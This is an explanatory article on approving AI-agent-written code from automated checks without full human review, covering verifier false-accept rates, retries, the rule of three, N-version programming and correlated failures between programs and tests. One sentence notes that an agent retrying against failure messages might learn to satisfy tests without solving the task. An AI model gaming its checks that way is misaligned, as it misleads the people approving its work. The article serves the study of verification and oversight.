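# Independent verifiers for approving code without reading every line

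## What does it mean to approve code without reading it?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it goes into use. On most teams, the author submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that shows the old lines beside the new ones. A colleague reads it, comments and sometimes asks for revisions. Once the colleague approves it, the team merges the change into the shared code. Software usually runs automated checks as well, such as building the program and running its tests each time someone opens a pull request.

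Approving code without reading it means deciding from the results of checks, and perhaps a summary of the change, without following the code line by line. AI coding agents have made this a practical question because they can produce more code in minutes than a colleague can read in a day. An agent takes a task in plain language, then writes, runs and revises code with little supervision.

### The terms

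The *generator* is the person or program that wrote the code under review, now usually an AI coding agent. The *verifier* is one or more automated checks that accept or reject the code. *Sign-off* is an accountable person's decision that a change may be used. Because a verifier cannot be held accountable, sign-off stays with a person, even when that person has decided in advance to approve all changes of a certain kind that pass the checks.

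Suppose a generator writes a function that splits a restaurant bill. Its *specification*, a statement of what the code must do that is precise enough to check against, might require that every share is a whole number of cents, the shares add up to the bill, and no two shares differ by more than one cent. A *test* runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. The *oracle* is the source of that answer. For a bill of 100 cents and three diners, the oracle could be a person who works out the shares by hand as 34, 33 and 33 cents.

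Suppose the function gives all the leftover cents to the first diner. On 100 cents it returns 34, 33 and 33, and passes. On 101 cents it returns 35, 33 and 33, which breaks the specification, but nobody wrote a test for 101. Wrong code that the verifier passes is called a *false accept*. A different function might return 33, 33 and 34 on 100 cents. The specification allows this because it does not set an order, but a test that requires 34 first would fail the function. Correct code that the verifier fails is called a *false reject*. False rejects are a nuisance, but people discover them when they look into the failure. A false accept gives no signal until the bug does harm.

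Code can also be checked with types, evals and proofs. A *type* is a label on a piece of data, such as "whole number of cents", and a tool can confirm before the program runs that the code uses the data consistently with its label. Types would stop the bill splitter from adding a diner's name to an amount, but they would not ordinarily catch the 35. An *eval* is a scored set of cases for work where quality is a rate or a judgement and no single output is right, such as the wording of the message that asks each diner to pay. A machine-checked *proof* is a logical argument, which another program can check step by step, that the code meets its specification on every input the specification covers. A proof about the bill splitter would cover 101 cents and every other bill, provided the specification is right.

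### What reading the code was meant to provide

Code review is meant to find defects, but teams have also used it to spread knowledge of the system and to settle who answers for a change. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026) argues that the author should supply evidence that the change works, and that reviewers should focus on risk, intent and accountability. Two older studies at Microsoft are rather discouraging about review as a way to find defects. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that developers named defects as their main reason for reviewing, but their comments dealt with defects less often than they expected. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka et al., 2015) reported that about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect.

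That figure is a share of comments, not a catch rate, which would require knowing how many defects the code originally held. Ordinary review records don't include that number. In *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, Cohen and colleagues (2006) examined about 2,500 reviews at Cisco and found that reviewers reported fewer defects per line as changes grew. They worked for SmartBear, which sold review tools, and advised keeping changes under 200 lines if possible and under 400 in any case.

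Review kept up with the supply of code for decades, which Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes to luck. A senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so nobody had to plan for review capacity, and people also learned how the system fitted together by reading each other's changes. Agents have removed that speed advantage, along with some of the clues that let reviewers skip code safely. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), based on design sessions with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 professionals, lists what a reviewer used to know about a colleague: how senior they were, which parts of the code they knew well, and which parts they tended to rush. The reviewer could also ask the colleague questions. A language model's output looks equally assured in the easy parts and where the model was close to guessing, so a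 reviewer with no other information has reason to read every line, which becomes less feasible as changes grow.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm met the goal, with active developers averaging 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of the AI tools, but they cannot tell how much of the remaining increase,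 which reached all developers at once, came from AI.

The total volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also left written comments on fewer pull requests, down from 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half.

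Reverts, the pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of the total. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors did not open bug fixes more readily than new features. The revert share is too coarse a measure to show that reading the code had never achieved much, because a revert happens only when someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it. He and colleagues point out that rising volume dilutes the share, that the AI label may have gone to safer changes, and that neither measure captures undiscovered defects, incidents in service or code that is getting harder to maintain. They read their result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems about right.

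Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, study far more firms in less detail. They use records from Jellyfish, a platform that engineering organisations use to track their work, to compare firms before and after they adopted AI tools. The comparison relies on firms having adopted at different times. In the August version of the paper, coding agents raised the number of lines added by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured as tasks closed once the code is live, showed no statistically significant increase. The November revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that in this revision pull requests rose by 35.7% and closed tasks by 13.7%, though the result for closed tasks was borderline. The time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56.1%, and comments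 per change rose by 38.6%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

So people at these firms mostly responded to the extra code by reviewing more. Woodruff had written days earlier that overloaded teams tend to rubber-stamp changes, but withdrew the claim after seeing the data, with two reservations. Firms that pay for engineering analytics are presumably more disciplined than most, and counting bug reports is very different from counting outages. The single company differs less from these firms than it first appears, because its AI-written changes also drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same author and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. It kept up by letting much of its work skip human review, rather than by reviewing faster.

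Hiring more reviewers would help less than one might expect, because reviewers need time to learn the code. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. According to Woodruff, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Firms have an incentive to speed up review even if both numbers are wrong. A firm can get part of the way to the larger increase by building trustworthy checks or by simply approving code sooner, and approval times alone don't show which it did.

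The picture is more mixed in open-source projects, where nobody has to review anything. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of how people and AI tools share work in these projects, found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person together with an AI tool had received no review or comment from anyone else, and that these changes merged faster than changes people wrote alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand changed lines in open-source AI projects have fallen by roughly half since early 2024, including on code with no trace of AI. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found something similar with a stronger design, comparing 669 developers who began working alongside agents with 228 in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and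 more permissive in both groups. Thinner review therefore looks like a general drift in how people develop software, and a project's own use of agents does not explain all of it.

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran the survey. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI code review tool and so had an interest in finding that review is a problem. Among respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not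 every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

Using AI to help with the reading does not seem to remove the difficulty of keeping up with the volume of code either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, nearly all of whom had some experience with AI review, and its results do not support the idea that AI review solves this problem.

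### The claim to test

If people cannot read all the code, they need another basis for approving it. The following sections examine the claim that *approval is justified when the approver has good reason to believe that the verifier would have rejected wrong code*.

The condition is about how the verifier would treat wrong code, even if, as far as anyone knows, none was written. In the bill example, the single test at 100 cents passes both the correct function and the faulty one, so an approver who knows this learns very little from a pass, even if the function is correct. Adding a test at 101 cents makes a pass more informative, because the new test would catch this particular mistake. How much a pass should count can be calculated from how often the verifier accepts wrong code and how often the generator produces it. "Wrong" here means wrong for the people who need the software, so a verifier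 that correctly enforces a mistaken specification still produces false accepts.

Even a very good verifier replaces only part of code review. It can find defects, but nobody learns how the system works by watching a check pass. A team that has stopped reading code altogether has to learn that some other way.

The same condition applies to human reading. A reviewer who scrolls through 2,000 changed lines and clicks "approve" has little reason to think they would have noticed a serious mistake, so their approval is hardly better justified than one based on the bill splitter's single test.

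## How much confidence does a passed check give?

Suppose an AI coding agent gets 70% of its changes right, and the verifier rejects 90% of the wrong changes and 2% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 700 are correct, and 686 of those pass. The other 300 are wrong, and 30 of those pass too. So 716 changes pass, and about 96% of them are correct.

This sum is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let *p* be the share of changes that are correct before any checking, *t* the share of correct changes that pass, and *f* the share of wrong changes that pass, which is the false-accept rate. A change is correct and passes with probability *pt*. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. So

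P(correct, given a pass) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.686 / 0.716 ≈ 0.958

Odds show the verifier's contribution separately. Before the check, the odds that a change is correct are 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. A pass multiplies them by *t*/*f*, the verifier's pass rate on correct changes divided by its pass rate on incorrect ones. Here that is 0.98/0.10 = 9.8, which gives about 23 to 1. The starting odds depend on the generator, so a pass from the same verifier gives a different level of confidence when the generator changes.

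False rejects have much less effect than false accepts on the chance that a passed change is correct. If the verifier rejected 20% of correct changes instead of 2%, a passed change would still be correct about 95% of the time. If it rejected only 2% but accepted 20% of wrong changes instead of 10%, the figure would be 92%. False rejects can still be common. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a widely used scoring script for school maths problems that looks for the words "The answer is". It marks many correct solutions wrong because they are phrased differently. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own test suite, of which 24 failed correct work and two passed incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. The count probably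 understates the false accepts, since nobody has an obvious reason to investigate a pass.

Measuring *f* has the same difficulty, because it requires running the verifier on code known to be wrong, and identifying that code takes a better oracle than the verifier itself. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed a benchmark's entire test suite and then failed on a newly generated input. Using that suite as the oracle would have counted the program as correct. Such errors tend to make measured false-accept rates too low.

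### What a second verifier adds

Suppose the team adds a second verifier with the same rates and requires a change to pass both. If the two verifiers' mistakes are independent, the second catches 27 of the 30 wrong changes that the first let through. It also rejects 2% of the 686 correct changes, leaving 672. Of the 675 changes that pass both verifiers, 672 are correct, or about 99.6%.

If the new verifier catches only 30% of what the old one missed, 21 wrong changes remain and about 97% of the approved changes are correct. The new verifier still catches 90% of all wrong changes in this scenario, so a team that measured each verifier separately would get the same results as if the two were independent. A pass from an independent second verifier would multiply the odds that a change is correct by another 9.8, but a pass from this one multiplies them by 0.98/0.70, or 1.4.

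In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) write the joint false-accept rate of two verifiers as the product of their separate rates plus a term for dependence. Here the product is 0.01 and the joint rate is 0.07, so dependence contributes 0.06. The paper's estimate of this term for two related language models judging code repairs is also 0.06, with an uncertainty interval of 0.001 to 0.133.

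Adding more checks from the same source may therefore help very little. In *Verification Trap* (2026), an AI verifier that shared the generator's false premise wrote the tests used to choose among 64 candidate programs. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often the selection went wrong on one benchmark and reduced errors modestly on another. In general, an additional required check raises confidence only if it rejects a larger share of the remaining wrong changes than of the remaining correct ones.

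### What retrying does

The calculation so far assumes one attempt per task, but coding agents usually run the checks, see a failure and try again. If only 5% of attempts at a hard task are correct, the original single verifier passes 49 correct attempts and 95 wrong ones out of every 1,000, so about two thirds of accepted attempts are wrong.

If the agent submits the first attempt that passes, the number of attempts it may make changes the outcome as follows.

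| Attempts allowed | Nothing passes | Submits correct code | Submits wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 46.0% | 18.4% | 35.7% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 26.8% | 52.0% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 32.5% | 63.0% |

The verifier usually blocks an agent that gets one attempt, but an agent that gets 20 almost always gets something through, and it is usually wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact formula behind the third column. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and *s* is the chance that it passes at all, then *N* attempts end in correct code with probability (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*). However large *N* gets, this cannot exceed *a*/*s*, the share of passes that are correct, here 34%. The formula assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. An agent that learns from the failure messages might do better, or it might get better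 at satisfying the tests without solving the task.

Retrying a single task makes a pass more likely, but each pass is as likely to be correct as before. Across a mixture of tasks, passes on later attempts are less reliable because a task that has already failed a check is more likely to be hard. Suppose three quarters of tasks are easy, with 92% of attempts correct, and a quarter are hard, with 5% correct. The average is still about 70%, and a pass on the first attempt is right about 96% of the time. A pass on the second attempt is right 77% of the time, and a pass on the third only 45%. If the agent may keep trying until something passes, 83% of all submissions are correct. An approver who sees only the final pass can't tell how many attempts it took, so the number of attempts should appear beside the result.

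In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in real programs. They took short Python tasks from HumanEval and MBPP and used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites as the oracle. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, and the hard tasks that remained produced more false accepts. Retrying does not lower the verifier's false-accept rate, so some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts.

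They also calculated the best number of attempts when each false accept carries a penalty. With a penalty of four times the value of a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. The decline was much more gradual for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why. People wrote the tests, and the researchers assumed that the tests never rejected a correct program, so the exact numbers may not carry over to tests that an agent writes.

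Later work has confirmed the ceiling but complicated the comparison between weak and strong models. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs made up a larger share of a weak model's passing programs than of a strong model's. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass and found that it rises with the strength of the generator, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on the HumanEval tests. These findings can both be true because a weak model's mistakes are easier to catch but much more numerous. Suppose a weak generator is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong one is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If 98% of correct programs pass in both cases, a passing program has about an 88% chance of being correct if it came from the weak generator and 97% if it came from the strong one.

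A test suite's false-accept rate, *f*, can change with the generator that writes the code. A team that measured a 10% rate with last year's agent and then switched to the strong generator in this example would expect 99% of passed changes to be correct, when only 97% would be. The passes would contain three times as many wrong changes as the team expected. Iyengar concludes that the verifier must be measured again whenever the generator changes. For verifiers that give a score, resetting the pass mark removed the effect in the experiments, but ordinary pass/fail tests have no pass mark to reset.

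### What failure-free testing can show

Sometimes the question is how often one particular program will fail in use. Running it on random inputs gives an estimate. If the program fails on a share *q* of inputs, it survives *n* random runs without a failure with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs, that is about 5%. So 300 clean runs are good evidence that the rate is below 1%, because a program with a higher rate would have survived them less than one time in twenty. The general version is called the *rule of three*: after *n* runs with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from solving (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.)

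The faulty bill splitter, which gives all leftover cents to the first diner, fails on a third of all bills for three people. Testing ten random bills would expose it 98% of the time. Testing 300 random bills would almost certainly miss a bug that affects one bill in a million, and the rule of three doesn't exclude such a bug.

The rule holds only if the test inputs come from the same mix as real use, which is hard to arrange for software nobody has used yet. The oracle must also detect every failure, and the code must stay the same, so fixing a bug resets the count to zero. Finally, the runs must be independent, which is easy to get wrong. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, 1,877 revised programs passed extra tests, and hidden tests found no errors in any of them. The programs were all attempts at the same 30 tasks, so they were not independent. Treating them as 1,877 independent trials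 would put the error rate below 0.16%, but with 30 as the sample size the bound is 9.5%.

Even when every assumption holds, the rule is useless if the required failure rate is low enough. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers systems such as flight controls, which might be required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take about 30 billion hours of testing without a failure.

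The two NASA researchers then examined two ways around the problem. One was to fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

The other approach was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, a system that runs once a second has roughly a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be as high as one in 100. Testing cannot establish whether the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than independence predicts. A century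 of testing would probably not show a single joint failure. For the same reason, a team that has never seen two very good verifiers miss the same bug cannot conclude from this that the verifiers are independent.

Butler and Finelli argued only that testing cannot show that such software is reliable enough, not that the software is unreliable. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful and argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

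Most software has much easier requirements than flight control. Showing that a function fails on fewer than one input in a million takes three million clean runs. If each run takes a millisecond, that is 50 minutes on one machine. The test also needs an automatic oracle that can judge three million answers, which will often be the harder part.

### Approving some changes and escalating the rest

*Selective acceptance* means approving changes automatically only where the measured share of wrong code among accepted changes is low, and sending the rest to a person. In the mixture of tasks above, code that passes is correct 99% of the time on easy tasks and 34% of the time on hard ones. A team that could tell easy tasks from hard ones could approve the easy passes and read the others, which would give it much more confidence without improving the verifier.

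Teams usually can't measure difficulty directly, so they need a score that stands in for it. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) showed how to choose a cutoff on such a score for image classifiers. The method uses past cases with known answers to look for a cutoff above which the error rate is acceptably low. It tests an upper confidence limit on that error rate, so a lucky set of past cases is less likely to mislead.

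*Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025) applied the idea to code. Its score averaged the model's own confidence with the share of held-out tests that the code passed. On HumanEval tasks, the share of wrong programs from an older OpenAI model fell from 30.5% to 11.2%, while the system still answered 78% of the tasks. "Wrong" meant failing on more than 30% of generated inputs, which is rather lenient, but the usual stricter count gave similar figures. On harder programming problems, a stronger model's error rate fell from 43% to 22%, but the system declined two thirds of the tasks. The method could not reach its target with a model whose confidence was a poor guide to correctness. The guarantee also holds only while new tasks resemble the ones used to set the cutoff.

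Meta uses selective acceptance on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes without human review. RADAR first applies fixed rules about who or what wrote the change and which code it touches. A machine-learned model then ranks changes by their risk of causing an incident in service. By default, a change written by a person must rank among the safest 5% to be considered, while one from a trusted automated source can qualify if it ranks among the safest 50%. Some automated sources must also have gone 60 days without causing an incident. Finally, an AI reviewer has to classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Changes that fail any of these checks go to a person.

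RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Those changes were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR picks changes because they look unlikely to cause incidents, so one would expect a low incident rate even if its AI reviewer added nothing. Adams and colleagues say that the comparison is not a causal estimate.

A random audit would measure the error rate among accepted changes more directly. If a team picked 300 automatically approved changes at random, examined each thoroughly and found nothing wrong, the rule of three would put the share of wrong changes below about 1%. The bound covers only mistakes that the examination could find, and the team would have to repeat the audit after changing the generator or loosening the cutoff.

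## Do programs and their checks fail together?

Whoever writes a test for the bill splitter has to work out the right shares for the chosen bill, which is the same problem the generator had to solve. If the test writer also thinks that the first diner should pay all the leftover cents, the test for 101 cents will check for 35, 33 and 33, and the faulty program will pass. A *common-mode failure* occurs when a single cause, like this misunderstanding, makes the generator and the verifier, or two verifiers, go wrong on the same input.

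Decades before AI wrote code, engineers began to study how often separately written programs fail together, because they hoped to use several programs so that each could compensate for faults in the others.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The majority vote among separately written programs that Butler and Finelli analysed is a form of *N-version programming*, which Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed in the 1970s. N teams each write a program from the same specification without contacting each other, hoping that the programs will rarely fail on the same input.

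The Airbus A310 applied the idea to its slats and flaps, using two programs to control them and disconnecting the system when the programs disagreed. Some advocates also proposed testing two versions by running them on many inputs and counting the output as correct whenever they agreed, so that nobody had to work out the answers. A team that has one AI model write the code and another write the tests relies on agreement in much the same way.

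Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

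The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. From the individual failure rates, Knight and Leveson calculated *P*, the probability that two or more programs would fail on the same input if failures were independent. Over *n* inputs one would expect *nP* joint failures, and the statistic

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*))

measures how far the observed number, *K*, lies from that expectation, in standard deviations. The failure rates imply about 126 joint failures in a million inputs. The researchers counted 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. That makes *z* about 100, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

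Some of the programs shared mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The researchers did not think an unclear specification had caused any of the shared faults. The ones they had analysed all involved programs from both universities, which makes shared teaching an unlikely explanation.

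Avizienis and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a casual classroom exercise, not N-version programming as they practised it, with strict rules on communication and more thorough testing. In their own experiment with six versions, they had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because programs with different faults can fail on the same input. They added that the rival experiment's 64-page specification had dictated the algorithms, which left little room for diversity. The reply is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but it also cites a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, whose results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. One of the critics,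 John Kelly, had taken part in that experiment.

N-version programming still helped a great deal in the 1986 data. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three that decided by vote. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups would have been about 0.000001. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that despite the better average, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

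Knight and Leveson suspected that tests have the same problem, since people who write test data are likely to make the errors that programmers make. They cited a study of eight program versions in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused versions to fail together.

### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors have no contact. Consider all the programmers who might do the job, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them whose program would fail on input *x*. A random program then fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use. On any particular input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging this over the inputs gives

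P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail on an input if their failures were independent. The second, the variance of θ, is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so two programs will then fail together more often, on average, than if their failures were independent.

Suppose a third of all bills for three diners leave two cents over when split evenly, 30% of programs mishandle those bills, and no program mishandles the rest. A random program then fails on 10% of bills on average. If failures were independent, two random programs would fail together on 1% of bills, but they fail together on 3% because all the failures occur in the same third. When one program fails, the bill must be one that leaves two cents over, so the chance that the other program also fails rises from 10% to 30%.

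Shared failures can more than triple the number of versions a majority vote needs to reach a given reliability. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average on two inputs in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. When they assumed that some inputs were harder than others, with a particular spread of difficulty, reaching that rate took 17 versions. If most programmers get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong on that input.

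The formula counts every input on which both programs are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. If a program and its test are wrong in different ways, the test fails and someone investigates. A false accept of this kind happens only when both give the same wrong answer, so the joint failure rate is an upper limit on the rate of these false accepts.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that come from different methods, such as different languages or development processes. Each method has its own θ, and

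P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method A leads 30% of programmers to mishandle bills with two leftover cents, while method B leads 30% to mishandle bills with one. Programs from either method still fail on 10% of bills on average, but a program from A and a program from B never fail on the same bill.

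On average, the two programs in a mixed pair fail together no more often than the average for the two unmixed pairs, because *ab* is never more than (*a*² + *b*²)/2. They can still fail together more often than two programs from the better method if the other method is bad enough. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, so a team would have to measure it.

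### When language models write the versions

Estimating θ takes many programs for the same task, which were too expensive to produce before language models could write them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. Each model attempted each problem five times for every combination of five programming languages and three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. This produced about 200,000 programs. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed a basic screening, as an N-version project would, and ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem plus about 20 edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

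For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number one would expect by chance. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and the other fails *F*₂, the expected overlap is *F*₁*F*₂/*T*. With *O* for the observed overlap, the statistic is

*Z* = (*O* − *F*₁*F*₂/*T*) / √(*F*₁*F*₂(*T* − *F*₁)(*T* − *F*₂) / (*T*²(*T* − 1)))

Two programs that each fail two of ten tests should share 0.4 failures on average, which would make *Z* zero. If they fail the same two tests, *Z* is 3.

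The average *Z* was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. On ordinary tests, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. The formula treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the excess presumably arises because some tests are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee described, and not from a habit peculiar to language models. Shared failures are a problem for a team that relies on a second program, whatever their cause.

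The researchers then simulated majority votes. The average reliability, meaning the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. To separate the effect of dependence from the quality of the programs, they divided each gain by the gain the same programs would have achieved if they had failed independently. Overall, this ratio was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. The next table shows the ratio by what the programs in a group had in common.

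| Programs in the group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different models, languages or prompts (same figure for each) | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Switching from one model to several helped the most, and varying the prompt hardly helped at all. The choice of models also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.59 of the independent gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98. The most reliable pair reached 0.97.

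Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 of the faulty programs by hand and found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. One problem was to find which values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the layout. Programs can therefore share a misunderstanding even when *Z* is low.

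Contest problems have precise specifications and, in this experiment, one right output for each input. The researchers argue that this is a best case for independence, because production code adds ambiguous requirements that several models could misread in the same way. That is plausible but untested, and larger programs also leave more room for different designs, which could have the opposite effect. The experiment did not include the largest models of its time, so the exact figures may not hold for the coding agents that teams use in late 2026. It also compared programs only with other programs, not with test suites. A test suite can miss a fault even if all its expected answers are right, because it may leave out the inputs that would expose the fault.

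### Tests written by language models

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took AI-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. LiveCodeBench takes its expected outputs from reference solutions, so its tests probably missed the faults because their inputs did not expose them. On its own, this result shows that the tests were too weak, which can happen without the programs and tests sharing a misunderstanding.

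Their other results are better evidence of shared blind spots. When they mapped the errors in faulty programs, language models' errors clustered tightly, while human errors were much more varied. Test suites built mostly from AI-generated material were much worse at detecting human-written bugs than AI-written ones. When models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, many tests were invalid, and the suites often detected fewer than 60% of faulty programs. AI-written solutions did substantially better on these tests than on official ones.

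Clustering could also be useful, since a team that knows its generator's typical errors can write tests for them. A test writer with the same habits as the generator is less likely to write those tests, even if it hasn't seen the code.

Generating more tests of the same kind soon stops helping. Ma and colleagues estimate that *n* tests are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between the tests' chances of detecting a fault. With ρ = 0.1, no number of tests is worth more than ten independent ones. If each test has a 20% chance of detecting a fault, the suite's detection rate then levels off at about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Detection rates in their experiments levelled off in a similar way.

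### Different models, same wrong answer

Having a different company's model write the tests may not prevent this, because models from different companies can give the same wrong answers. Most of the evidence on how often they do so comes from outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong. Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of such questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Agreement was higher among more accurate models.

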